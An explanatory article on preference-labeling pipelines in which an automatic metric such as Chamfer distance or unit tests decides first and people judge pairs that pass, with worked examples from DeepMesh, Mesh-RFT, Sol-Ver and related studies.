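# Preference labeling in which an automatic metric decides first and people judge what passes

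## What are preference labels, and what is a lexicographic order?

A preference label records which of two outputs from a model is better. Developers of language models, image generators and other generative systems collect many of these labels and train on them so that the model produces more outputs like the winners. Usually a person, or an AI model standing in for one, supplies the label. Some developers instead have a program score both outputs first. If only one reaches a set score, it wins and no person looks at the pair. If both reach it, a person picks the one they prefer. If neither does, the developers leave the pair out of the training data. This method ranks outputs first by a measurable property and then by human judgment, a kind of ranking that economists call a lexicographic order.

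### Why developers train on comparisons

A developer can write down the right answer to some requests, such as who is president of the United States, but not to many others. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote a competent poem, and no formula settles which is better, yet most readers could pick a favorite in a minute. Much of the case for using comparisons is that it is far easier for people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

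A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a label marking which is preferred. Ideally both outputs come from the model in training or a close relative of it, because each family of models has its own habits and the labels should address those habits. Some labeling interfaces let people rate how strongly they prefer one output. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale from the AI company Anthropic that had no option for a tie. The developers still reduced each answer to a plain win or loss before training the reward model, so the data no longer distinguished a slight preference from a strong one.

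The label is also purely relative, so the winner may be a bad answer paired with a worse one. A model can still learn something from a well-labeled pair in which both answers are wrong. Ordinary preference training can keep such pairs, but the fixed-order pipelines described above discard them when both outputs fail the check.

A label also doesn't have to come from anyone's opinion. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and label the correct one the winner, using an automatic check (a program or metric that scores an output without a person) to tell them apart. Lambert also describes labels that follow from how the developer made the pair. For example, a developer can ask a model for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that condition, and label the first poem the winner for the stricter prompt. Nobody has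 to read either poem, though checking the initial letters would catch the cases where the model ignored the instruction.

### From pairs to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to improve a model using these pairs. In the recipe OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first fine-tune a text-completion model on example questions and answers. Next they collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, which scores any output. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores these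 answers in place of human labelers because no team of people could score every answer a training run produces.

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A should win 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, about 70% when its reward is higher by 0.85, and about 95% when it is higher by 3.

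Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the earlier example, where A leads by 0.85, the penalty is about 0.36 if the labeler also chose A. If the labeler chose B, it is about 1.21, and the training step changes the two scores more.

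The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A reward therefore has no built-in pass mark, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward. An automatic check with a threshold (the score at which an output counts as passing) judges each answer on its own.

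Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, but points out that it compresses judgments along many dimensions into a single number.

### The KL penalty and DPO

A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint will find outputs that score well and read badly. Typical symptoms are repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward and maximize

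average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over outputs the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy writing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy might produce only a few high-reward answers.

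The same paper introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For any given reward r, the best policy under the KL penalty gives each output the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this formula shows that an output's reward equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term shared by every answer to that prompt. The shared term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward. The developer can therefore write the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of these probability ratios and train the policy itself to predict the labels.

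DPO widens the gap between the winner's probability and the loser's, each measured relative to the reference model. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get larger updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. The winner doesn't necessarily become more likely as the gap widens. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the loser's falling further.

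The parameter β controls how far the policy may depart from the reference, with lower values allowing larger changes. Suppose A's reward again exceeds B's by 0.85. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^0.85, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1, the exponent becomes 8.5, and the same modest preference multiplies the ratio by almost 5,000.

DPO needs only a file of prompts, winners and losers. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. DPO runs the same way whether a person or a program wrote the labels, so a developer can mix both kinds in one file.

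### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks items by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties on the first. Dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. The usual Olympic medal table also works this way. A country with 10 golds ranks above one with 9, however many silvers each has.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, a lexicographic order over two goods ranks bundle A above bundle B if A has more of the first good, or if they have equal amounts of the first and A has more of the second. No amount of the second good can make up for having less of the first, and in some cases no single score can represent such an order.

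A weighted sum does allow such trades. If a gold earns three points and a silver two, the second country overtakes the first, by 67 points to 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of choosing between designs for a new building, where cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety all matter. One common way to settle the conflicts is to score each aspect and add up the weighted scores. Somebody has to choose the weights, and people may well disagree about them. With such a sum, a handsome enough façade can make up for a poor escape route, unless fire safety is weighted so heavily that no possible difference in looks could outweigh it.

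In a strict lexicographic order, the second criterion rarely matters when the first is measured finely. If the architect ranks designs by evacuation time to the second, a one-second advantage outweighs any difference in looks, and looks count only in the rare case of an exact tie. Building codes avoid this with a threshold. The client can choose on looks among all the designs that meet the fire code. The threshold reduces the measurement to two grades, pass and fail, so ties are common and the second criterion often decides. Pipelines that check first and ask people afterwards use a threshold in the same way.

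Researchers have also built lexicographic priorities directly into reinforcement learning. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as its motivating example. Some of those laws have absolute priority over others, and there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward that respects this. The paper's algorithms take several rewards in order of importance and search for policies that do as well as possible on the first, then choose among those by the second, and so on. Preference labeling with an automatic check first instead combines both criteria in one set of winners and losers before training starts.

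### Why put the check first?

The plainest reason to let an automatic metric decide first is to save money. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Running a short script over two outputs is usually cheap as well. At $5 a label, 10,000 pairs cost $50,000, and each thousand pairs that a program can settle saves $5,000. Human labels are also slow. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 that takes six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers of labels for mathematics or code may have to book weeks ahead.

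Automatic metrics can also be more reliable than human judgment. People who compare answers tend to favor long ones and certain kinds of formatting, give too much weight to the opening words, and reward answers that agree with them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also have trouble evaluating complex behavior from systems that outperform them. Some properties are easier to measure than to see. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, so how tidy the code looks has no effect on the outcome. A viewer may not notice that the surface of a three-dimensional model sits slightly off its target, but a geometric distance will detect it, and the mesh generator DeepMesh uses such a distance as its first test. A metric has this advantage only for the property it measures, so a unit test does not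 show whether the code is readable.

Then there are failures that make taste irrelevant. If a program crashes on every input, it hardly matters that its comments are elegant. The same idea appears in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. In one that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator has asked for five obscure artifacts from different cultures and periods. The rubric marks "exactly five" as a hard rule and treats clear, engaging writing as a softer principle. (It also lists a sense of intrigue among the hard rules, which would be difficult to check with a script.)

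Another example in the book, a set of instructions for writing science rubrics, defines an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", yet gives both essential and optional criteria a weight from 1 to 5. If a developer adds up those weights, an answer that meets two optional 3-point criteria but lacks a 5-point essential fact can outscore one that includes the fact but not the extras. If the developer checked for the essential fact first, the extras would matter only when comparing two answers that both contain it.

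## How does a metric-first labeling pipeline work, step by step?

To collect labels this way, a developer needs a model, an automatic check with a threshold, and people willing to compare outputs. The check and its threshold together form a gate, which runs before anyone looks at the outputs. For each prompt, the developer follows these steps:

1. Sample two outputs, A and B, from the model.
2. Score both with the automatic check and compare each score with the threshold.
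3. If both fail, discard the pair.
4. If only one passes, label it the winner.
5. If both pass, ask a person to choose the winner.

Suppose the prompt is a scan of a chair, and the model has to rebuild the chair as a 3D surface. The check measures how far the rebuilt surface lies from the scanned one, so lower scores are better, and the threshold is 0.1. Chair A scores 0.06, and chair B, which is missing a leg, scores 0.17. A wins without anyone looking at either chair, so this is a metric-decided pair.

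If B had kept all its legs, it might have scored 0.08. Both chairs would then pass and a person would choose between them, making this a human-decided pair. That person could pick B for its neater surface, even though A is slightly more accurate.

Now suppose A had also lost a leg and scored 0.15. Both chairs would fail and the developer would drop the pair, even though A is still closer to the scan. A lexicographic order doesn't require dropping it, because two failures tie on the first criterion and a person could break the tie by picking the better-looking chair. Discarding the pair avoids that extra judgment and keeps broken chairs from being labeled as winners.

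This gate passes or fails each output against a fixed threshold, regardless of how far apart the two scores are. A chair scoring 0.099 automatically beats one scoring 0.101, but a pair scoring 0.01 and 0.099 goes to a person because both pass.

### DeepMesh

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *DeepMesh* to train a generator of 3D meshes. A mesh represents a surface as a net of flat faces, usually triangles, joined at their edges. Artists who build meshes by hand arrange the faces in a regular pattern, which makes the object easier to edit, animate and texture. Standard conversion software follows the shape accurately but tends to produce far too many faces, arranged irregularly.

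DeepMesh is meant to produce meshes like those made by artists. It takes a point cloud (16,384 points sampled from an object's surface) and generates a mesh one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. After pre-training on about 500,000 meshes, the model could produce good results, but some of its outputs had holes or missing parts, and others were just ugly.

These faults need different judges. A program can detect a missing part by comparing the mesh with the original object. Zhao and colleagues had no model to score appearance, so they recruited volunteers to say which of two meshes looked better. A year later, there was still no well-established metric for how artist-like a mesh's layout is, so *Mesh-Pro* (2026), another project on artist-style meshes, used technical art experts to rank the outputs.

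### Chamfer distance

DeepMesh's automatic check is the Chamfer distance between the generated mesh and the true shape. To compute it, a program samples points from both surfaces. It measures the distance from each generated point to the nearest true point and takes the average, then does the same in the other direction and adds the two averages:

CD(G, T) = average over g in G of (distance from g to the nearest point of T) + average over t in T of (distance from t to the nearest point of G)

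G is the set of generated points and T is the set of true points. The sum needs both directions. If a generated chair lacks a leg but is otherwise perfect, the first average is close to zero because every generated point lies on or near the true chair. Only the second average reflects the missing leg, because it includes the true points on that leg.

For example, if the true shape is four points in a row, 0.6 apart, and the output reproduces only the first three exactly, the first average is 0. The second is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.6)/4, so the Chamfer distance is 0.15.

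Researchers use the same name for several formulas. *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) uses the formula above, while the survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) squares each distance before averaging, which would turn 0.15 into 0.09. *On the Evaluation of RGB-D-based Categorical Pose and Shape Estimation* (2022) leaves the distances unsquared but halves the total, giving 0.075. With a threshold of 0.1, the same output fails under the first formula and passes under the other two.

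The number of sampled points also matters. In the 2022 paper's comparison of two faulty reconstructions of a mug, the relative difference between their scores varies considerably with the number of points. A threshold is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the formula, the number of points and the scale of the objects. Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,024 points per surface when they evaluated their finished model, but their preprint doesn't include the formula.

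They also report the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest of these nearest-point distances instead of an average. In the four-point example it is 0.6. If the true shape had 400 points and the output missed only one, again by 0.6, the Chamfer distance would shrink to 0.0015 while the Hausdorff distance stayed at 0.6. A single stray triangle can therefore make a mesh's Hausdorff score much worse while barely changing its Chamfer score.

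### How DeepMesh's pairs were selected and labeled

Before generating any pairs, Zhao and colleagues filtered the inputs. They drew point clouds from the training data and from a hand-picked test set, then removed objects whose meshes had fewer than 5,000 faces. They also removed objects with an extremely high or low loss, meaning that a pre-trained model predicted the original mesh very poorly or very well. Very complex objects took too long to generate (the full-size model needed about 10 minutes for a mesh of more than 30,000 faces), and very simple ones seemed unrepresentative, so the labels come from objects of middling difficulty.

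The model then generated two meshes for each remaining point cloud, and the pairs went through the gate. The March 2025 preprint describes the three branches and a total of 5,000 preference pairs, but omits the threshold and the number of pairs in each branch. Zhao and colleagues published the work that October at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, and the accompanying *Supplementary Material for DeepMesh* (2025) gives both missing details. The threshold was a Chamfer distance of 0.1, and the model generated 10,822 pairs.

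| Result at the gate | Pairs | Share of all pairs | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meshes failed | 5,707 | 53% | The researchers discarded the pair |
| One mesh passed | 1,528 | 14% | The passing mesh won |
| Both meshes passed | 3,587 | 33% | Volunteers chose the winner |

That left 5,115 pairs for training, of which volunteers had labeled 70%. So although the metric came first, people chose most of the winners.

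The gate left the volunteers with 7,235 fewer comparisons to make, a reduction of about two thirds. Nearly four fifths of that reduction came from discarding pairs, and the rest came from automatic labels. Discarding pairs also wasted the time it took to generate more than 11,000 meshes. Because the generator is so slow, that could matter as much as the volunteers' time.

### What changed after training

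Zhao and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with DPO for 10 passes through the data. To evaluate it, they used 100 shapes made by another 3D generator and compared the model before and after DPO with two older systems, MeshAnythingV2 and BPT. The results in the preprint were:

| Measure | MeshAnythingV2 | BPT | DeepMesh without DPO | DeepMesh with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance (lower is better) | 0.1249 | 0.1425 | 0.1001 | 0.0884 |
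| Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | 0.2991 | 0.2796 | 0.1861 | 0.1708 |
| Share of user-study votes | 10% | 19% | 34% | 37% |

DPO reduced the Chamfer distance by about 12% and the Hausdorff distance by about 8%. But the pipeline also uses Chamfer distance as its gate, and in the 1,528 metric-decided pairs the winner was always the mesh with the lower Chamfer distance. The improvement on that measure therefore mainly shows that the training worked as intended, and is little evidence that the meshes got better in other ways. The Hausdorff distance is a somewhat more independent test, though it uses the same nearest-point distances. The preprint also does not state whether any of the 100 evaluation shapes came from the hand-picked test set that supplied some of the training pairs.

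Only the user study measures appearance, and the gain there was small. According to *Supplementary Material for DeepMesh*, 30 volunteers each picked the best of several unlabeled meshes 30 times, for a total of 900 votes. If the percentages in the table come from those votes, the model with DPO got about 333 and the one without about 306. If the two were equally popular, chance alone would typically produce a gap about as large as these 27 votes (the standard deviation is about 25). The study gives good evidence that people prefer DeepMesh to the older systems, but not that they prefer the version with DPO.

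Even a clear gain wouldn't have shown whether the metric-decided pairs, the human-decided pairs or both produced it. The preprint compares DPO on the full set of labels with no DPO, and includes no model trained only on automatic labels or only on human ones.

In a partial comparison in the ICCV supplement, Zhao and colleagues relabeled the 3,587 human-decided pairs by Chamfer distance and trained one model on each set of labels. The human labels led to a lower validation loss, which is the DPO loss on pairs held back from training. This loss starts at about 0.69, when the model is identical to its reference, and falls as the model learns to predict the labels. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues conclude that human annotation is necessary in addition to geometric metrics.

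The claim may be right, but this experiment is weak support for it. The supplement doesn't specify who labeled the held-back pairs. If people did, a model trained on human choices would naturally predict those labels better. If each model was tested on its own kind of label, the result might only mean that the Chamfer labels were harder to learn. That would be unsurprising, since both meshes in a pair had already passed and many of the remaining differences in distance could have been tiny. Either way, nobody looked at the meshes the two models later produced.

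The experiment also leaves out the 1,528 pairs that the metric decided, so it can't show whether volunteers would have picked the same winners. Another test in the supplement found that more pairs gave a lower validation loss, but it didn't vary the ratio of automatic to human labels. The supplement also doesn't report how often volunteers agreed with each other. If two volunteers often disagree about the same pair, many of the human labels reflect one person's taste rather than a shared preference.

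### Mesh-RFT, which uses only metrics

In *Mesh-RFT*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that manual labels are slow, expensive and subjective, and that relying on them had limited DeepMesh to 5,000 pairs. They used no human labelers. Their model generated eight meshes for each of 10,000 point clouds. Each set of eight can form 28 pairs, or 280,000 in total. Generating the meshes took about two days on 64 GPUs, and scoring all 80,000 took less than an hour on one machine.

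The program scored each mesh on three metrics:

- The Hausdorff distance measures how well the mesh fits the input point cloud.
- The boundary edge ratio is the share of edges that belong to only one face. In a closed surface every edge joins two faces, so the ratio is zero, and holes raise it.
- The topology score stands in for an artist's judgment. A program merges neighboring triangles into four-sided faces, then gives credit for how many triangles it could merge, how close the corners are to 90 degrees, and how regular and consistent the faces are.

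In what Liu and colleagues call a composite scoring system, a mesh won only if it was better on all three metrics. They didn't add the metrics into one total. If one mesh fitted the point cloud better and the other had fewer holes, the pair got no label. This rule, which economists call Pareto dominance, gives no metric priority, whereas DeepMesh's gate puts geometry ahead of appearance.

To test the scoring system, the researchers compared the pretrained model with three trained versions. N-DPO used labels based on Hausdorff distance alone, while S-DPO used the three-metric labels. M-DPO also used the three-metric labels, but changed the training loss to focus on the well-formed regions of winning meshes and the badly formed regions of losing ones.

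| Model | Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | Topology score (higher is better) | User-study score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.3196 | 76.5 | 30% |
| N-DPO | 0.2919 | 75.7 | 32% |
| S-DPO | 0.2625 | 77.9 | 35% |
| M-DPO | 0.2411 | 79.4 | 40% |

The 32% and 35% are for two models that both learned from automatic labels, one set based on a single metric and the other on three. They don't compare human labels with automatic ones, or DeepMesh's method with a newer one. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them. They add up to 137%, so they can't be shares of a single vote.

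N-DPO, trained on labels from Hausdorff distance alone, improved that distance but slightly lowered the topology score, which its labels didn't use. S-DPO, trained on the three-metric labels, improved both scores and even beat N-DPO on Hausdorff distance. This may be because a mesh that wins on all three metrics is usually clearly better, while one stray point can decide which of two nearly identical meshes wins on a single metric. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two sets of labels may also have differed in size.

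Mesh-RFT also outperformed DeepMesh itself, both in the user study and on 100 artist-made shapes, where its average Hausdorff distance was 0.1826 against DeepMesh's 0.2866. But the researchers could only test DeepMesh's smaller public version, which has about half as many parameters as their own model. The two systems also differ in their training data and in how they represent a mesh, so the result doesn't settle whether human labels are worth their cost.

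### Gap rules and filter rules

A pass/fail rule can also decide a pair on a trivial difference, if the two scores fall on either side of the threshold. A gap rule avoids this by letting the metric decide only when the scores differ by more than a set amount. Suppose that amount is a Chamfer distance of 0.03. A mesh at 0.04 automatically beats one at 0.09, because the gap is 0.05. If the scores are 0.09 and 0.11, the gap is only 0.02 and a person decides. (A developer could also drop the close pairs instead of paying for more labels.)

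A gap rule has no fixed standard of quality, so a terrible mesh can beat a worse one. It can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A filter rule keeps a pair only if both outputs pass the metric check, and it never chooses a winner. If meshes must score below 0.1 to pass, a pair scoring 0.04 and 0.09 goes to a person, who may prefer either one. The rule discards a pair scoring 0.05 and 0.30, even though the first mesh scores much better. Since the rejected mesh in every remaining pair has also passed, the labels don't directly train the model to avoid outputs that fail the check.

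The three rules treat the same pairs quite differently. In this table the threshold is 0.1, the required gap is 0.03, and people decide the close pairs under the gap rule:

| Chamfer distances of A and B | Pass/fail rule | Gap rule | Filter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.30 | A wins | A wins | Drop the pair |
| 0.09 and 0.11 | A wins | Ask a person | Drop the pair |
| 0.04 and 0.09 | Ask a person | A wins | Ask a person |
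| 0.15 and 0.30 | Drop the pair | A wins | Drop the pair |

With a filter rule, Zhao and colleagues would have kept only the 3,587 pairs in which both meshes passed. They used the same pairs to compare human labels with Chamfer labels, so the model they trained on the human labels in that experiment is in effect a filter-rule model. Comparing its meshes with those of the full DeepMesh model would have shown what the 1,528 pairs that the metric decided added.

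Developers can also combine the rules. *PostMesh* (Kwon, 2026) does so without any human labels. A mesh that fails a gate defined relative to its group loses automatically. Any other loser must trail the winner by more than half the group's standard deviation. A further check drops pairs in which the winner is worse on certain measures, such as fidelity to the input.

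## How does the threshold change the data and the trained model?

With a threshold of 0.1, two intact chairs with Chamfer distances of 0.06 and 0.08 both pass, and a person may prefer the second. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.07, the first chair wins automatically, which could reverse the label. At 0.05, both chairs fail and the developer discards the pair.

A stricter threshold always moves pairs in one direction, from human-decided to metric-decided to discarded. The number of pairs in each group depends mainly on the pass rate p, the share of the model's outputs that pass the gate.

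### Pass rates and pair shares

Suppose every output passes with the same probability p, and the two outputs in a pair pass or fail independently. Both pass with probability p × p. A passes alone with probability p(1 − p), and so does B. The shares are therefore:

- human-decided: p²
- metric-decided: 2p(1 − p)
- discarded: (1 − p)²

The first two groups make up the training data, a fraction p(2 − p) of all pairs. People judge p² of all pairs, so the human share of the training data is p²/[p(2 − p)] = p/(2 − p).

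| Pass rate | Human-decided | Metric-decided | Discarded | Human share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 82% |

People and the metric label equal numbers of pairs when p is two thirds. The metric labels the most pairs when p is one half.

This balance shifts as the model improves, even if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 pairs in each round of training and the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The number of human labels needed rises from 2,500 to 8,100, which at $5 a label raises the bill from $12,500 to $40,500. Automatic labels fall from 5,000 to 1,800, so the later rounds reflect much more human taste and much less of what the metric measures. The developer could tighten the threshold to keep the mix steady, but some thresholds are already as strict as they can be.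 If programs must already pass every test, the developer would have to write harder tests.

The pass rate can also change because the check changes. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write both programs and the unit tests for them. The share of programs that passed rose from round to round, but they attribute this mainly to the tests' expected answers becoming more accurate.

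### Prompts of unequal difficulty

The formulas above assume that every prompt is equally hard. If pass rates differ between prompts, with an average of m and a variance of v, the shares become:

- human-decided: m² + v
- metric-decided: 2m(1 − m) − 2v
- discarded: (1 − m)² + v

When the pass rate varies between prompts, the metric decides fewer pairs. People judge half of the pairs it no longer decides, and the developer discards the other half. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.1. The overall pass rate is 0.5, but the metric decides only 18% of the pairs, instead of the 50% it would decide if every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5. People decide 41%, and the developer discards the other 41%. If each prompt either always or never produces a pass, the metric decides no pairs.

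This effect was large in DeepMesh, where about 40% of the meshes passed. If all the objects had been equally hard, the metric would have decided 48% of the pairs, but it decided only 14%. People decided 70% of the kept pairs, not the 25% that p/(2 − p) predicts. The most likely explanation is that success depended mostly on the object, so two attempts at the same shape usually both passed or both failed.

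A developer planning a labeling budget should therefore run a pilot on a few hundred real pairs to estimate all three shares directly, since they can't be worked out from the overall pass rate.

### Very loose and very strict thresholds

If everything passes the automatic check, people label every pair and the result is ordinary human preference data. The developer still pays to run the check, but it doesn't affect the labels.

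Suppose the threshold is so strict that only 5% of outputs pass, and all prompts are equally hard. Of 10,000 pairs, the developer discards the 9,025 in which both outputs fail, the metric decides the 950 in which one passes, and people judge the 25 in which both pass. As the threshold rises, the human-judged pairs disappear first because both outputs must pass. If prompts vary in difficulty, the remaining pairs come mostly from easy prompts, so the model gets the least training on the prompts it fails most often.

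Sampling more outputs per prompt makes it more likely that some will pass. With two outputs and a 5% pass rate, the chance of at least one pass is just under 10%. With 16 outputs it is 56%, and the chance of at least two passes, enough for a human comparison, rises from 0.25% to 19%. However, this requires generating eight times as many outputs, which is a serious drawback for a model that takes minutes per output.

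There is some evidence that discarding most of the data can improve the trained model, up to a point. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that keeps an example only if enough separate evaluators agree about it. Requiring more of them to agree left fewer examples but gave better results on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. In a separate test of the acceptance threshold, results peaked when the method accepted 3.45% of examples and got worse near 1%. The method filters individual examples and has no human-decided pairs, so the 3.45% doesn't show where to set the threshold when people judge the pairs that pass.

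### Noise near the threshold

Many checks give a slightly different score each time they run. Chamfer distance, for example, changes with the points that the program samples. The variation hardly matters for an output far from the threshold, such as a chair with a missing leg, but it can determine the label when an output is close to the threshold.

Suppose mesh A has a true distance of 0.098 and mesh B one of 0.102, with a threshold of 0.1. If the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004, A passes 69% of the time and B 31%. The possible outcomes are:

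| Result at the gate | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 48% | A wins |
| Only B passes | 10% | B wins |
| Both pass | 21% | A person decides |
| Both fail | 21% | The developer discards the pair |

About one in six automatic labels for such a pair would be for the wrong mesh. The training file doesn't show how close the decision was, so DPO would treat the label the same way as one from a pair with a complete chair and a broken chair.

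Averaging four independent measurements halves the error, which in this example cuts the wrong labels to about one in 30. The developer could also ask a person whenever a score falls within, say, 0.008 of the threshold, though this would require more human labels. Unit tests have a similar problem even when they give the same result on every run, because they are only a sample of the possible tests. A program that passes seven tests out of ten might pass eight out of a different ten.

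Measurement error is only part of the trouble with close calls. Even a perfectly repeatable score may not track what people prefer when the difference is small. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, compares an automatic judge's scores with 2,990 human choices:

| Difference between the two scores | Human choices | Judge agreed with the person |
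|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

On the pairs with the smallest gap, the judge did no better than chance, yet a pass/fail rule can let such a judge pick a winner there. Some of the disagreement comes from the people, who agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time on the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged.

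### What happened when researchers varied a threshold

Lin and colleagues came closest to testing a pass/fail threshold directly, though their study used no human judges. Their system, Sol-Ver, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In each preference pair, the preferred program must pass every test, and the rejected one is a failing program for the same problem. In the first round, only 45% of the examples had a program that passed all its tests, so more than half produced no pairs.

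To use more of the data, they let a program win after passing only some of the tests, as long as it did better than its opponent. They trained a model with each rule and measured the percentage of problems it solved on two benchmarks. MBPP has fairly simple Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

| Tests the winner must pass | Training pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
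|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 25,525 | 36.00 | 22.41 |
| More than 50% | 20,457 | 37.00 | 25.75 |
| More than 75% | 13,158 | 40.80 | 26.18 |
| All | 12,525 | 40.80 | 25.97 |

Before preference training, the first-round model scored 38.60 and 24.86. The loosest rule doubled the number of pairs but left the model worse than before on both benchmarks. The two strictest rules improved both scores, with nearly identical results. Lin and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity, which fits these results.

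This result may not apply to other gates, for two reasons. First, Sol-Ver's tests can be wrong, because the model writes them. A correct program may pass only one test in five if the other four have the wrong expected answers. Requiring a high pass rate therefore removes bad tests as well as bad programs, and a developer with trusted tests might lose less by relaxing the rule. Second, the relaxed rules let the metric choose between two programs that both meet the threshold, such as one that passes 90% of the tests and one that passes 80%. In a metric-first pipeline with human labelers, a person would decide that pair.

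The smaller differences in the table may also be noise, since Lin and colleagues give one score per setting, without error bars. In another test, they kept the 75% rule and changed only how they picked the losing program. Choosing the lowest-scoring one instead of a random one reduced the MBPP score from 40.80 to 39.00, and choosing one with a middling score reduced it to 38.60. MBPP's standard test set has 500 problems, so these drops amount to 9 and 11 problems, compared with a gap of 24 between the loosest and strictest rules.

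In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead varied the minimum gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair. They built about a million Chinese preference pairs from answers that 15 language models wrote and eight of those models scored. To choose the gap, they tried several values on 1,000 prompts, each time dropping the closer pairs and training a model on the rest. Performance generally improved as the gap grew to 2 and then gradually declined. The number of prompts stayed the same, so a larger gap also left fewer pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether the decline came from having less data or from losing the subtler comparisons. People had no part in the labeling, although two postgraduate students later checked 240 of the finished pairs and judged about 91% sound.

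*AIR* (2025) offers some support for requiring the winner to meet a fixed standard, which a gap rule doesn't do. It compares pairs with similar gaps but different absolute scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Models trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did better than models trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less, by 9.35 points overall and by 17.1 points on ArenaHard, a reasoning benchmark. The suggested explanation is that models learn more clearly from two competent answers than from two poor ones, where the label may be mostly noise. This result favors discarding pairs in which both outputs fail. It doesn't show how high to set a gate, because changing a gate also changes the typical gap between winner and loser, which the experiment held steady.

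Nobody appears to have published a comparison of different thresholds for a pipeline in which people judge the pairs that pass. DeepMesh, for instance, reports results for only one threshold. The formulas can predict how a new threshold would change the number and mix of labels, but not whether people would prefer the resulting model's outputs.

Researchers could run such an experiment by generating one pool of pairs, having people label all of them, and applying several thresholds to the same pool. For each threshold, they would replace the human label with the metric's wherever only one output passed, discard pairs in which both failed, and train a model. Since a stricter threshold also shrinks the dataset, they would need a second set of models trained on equal numbers of pairs. Other people would compare the models' outputs without knowing which model produced which. The researchers could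 also use the full set of human labels to count how often people disagreed with the metric at each threshold. At $5 per label, labeling a pool the size of DeepMesh's would cost about $54,000.

### Thresholds that move with the model

A developer can avoid a fixed threshold by comparing each output with others for the same input. Kwon's mesh generator, PostMesh, makes 16 meshes for each shape and finds the median of the group on several measures. A mesh fails the gate if any of these is true:

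- Its Chamfer or Hausdorff distance from the input is more than 1.15 times the median.
- Its share of flipped faces, which point the wrong way, is more than 0.02 above the median.
- It has more tiny fragments than 1.5 times the median plus 5.
- It has fewer than half the median number of real parts.
- The model's output doesn't decode into a mesh at all.

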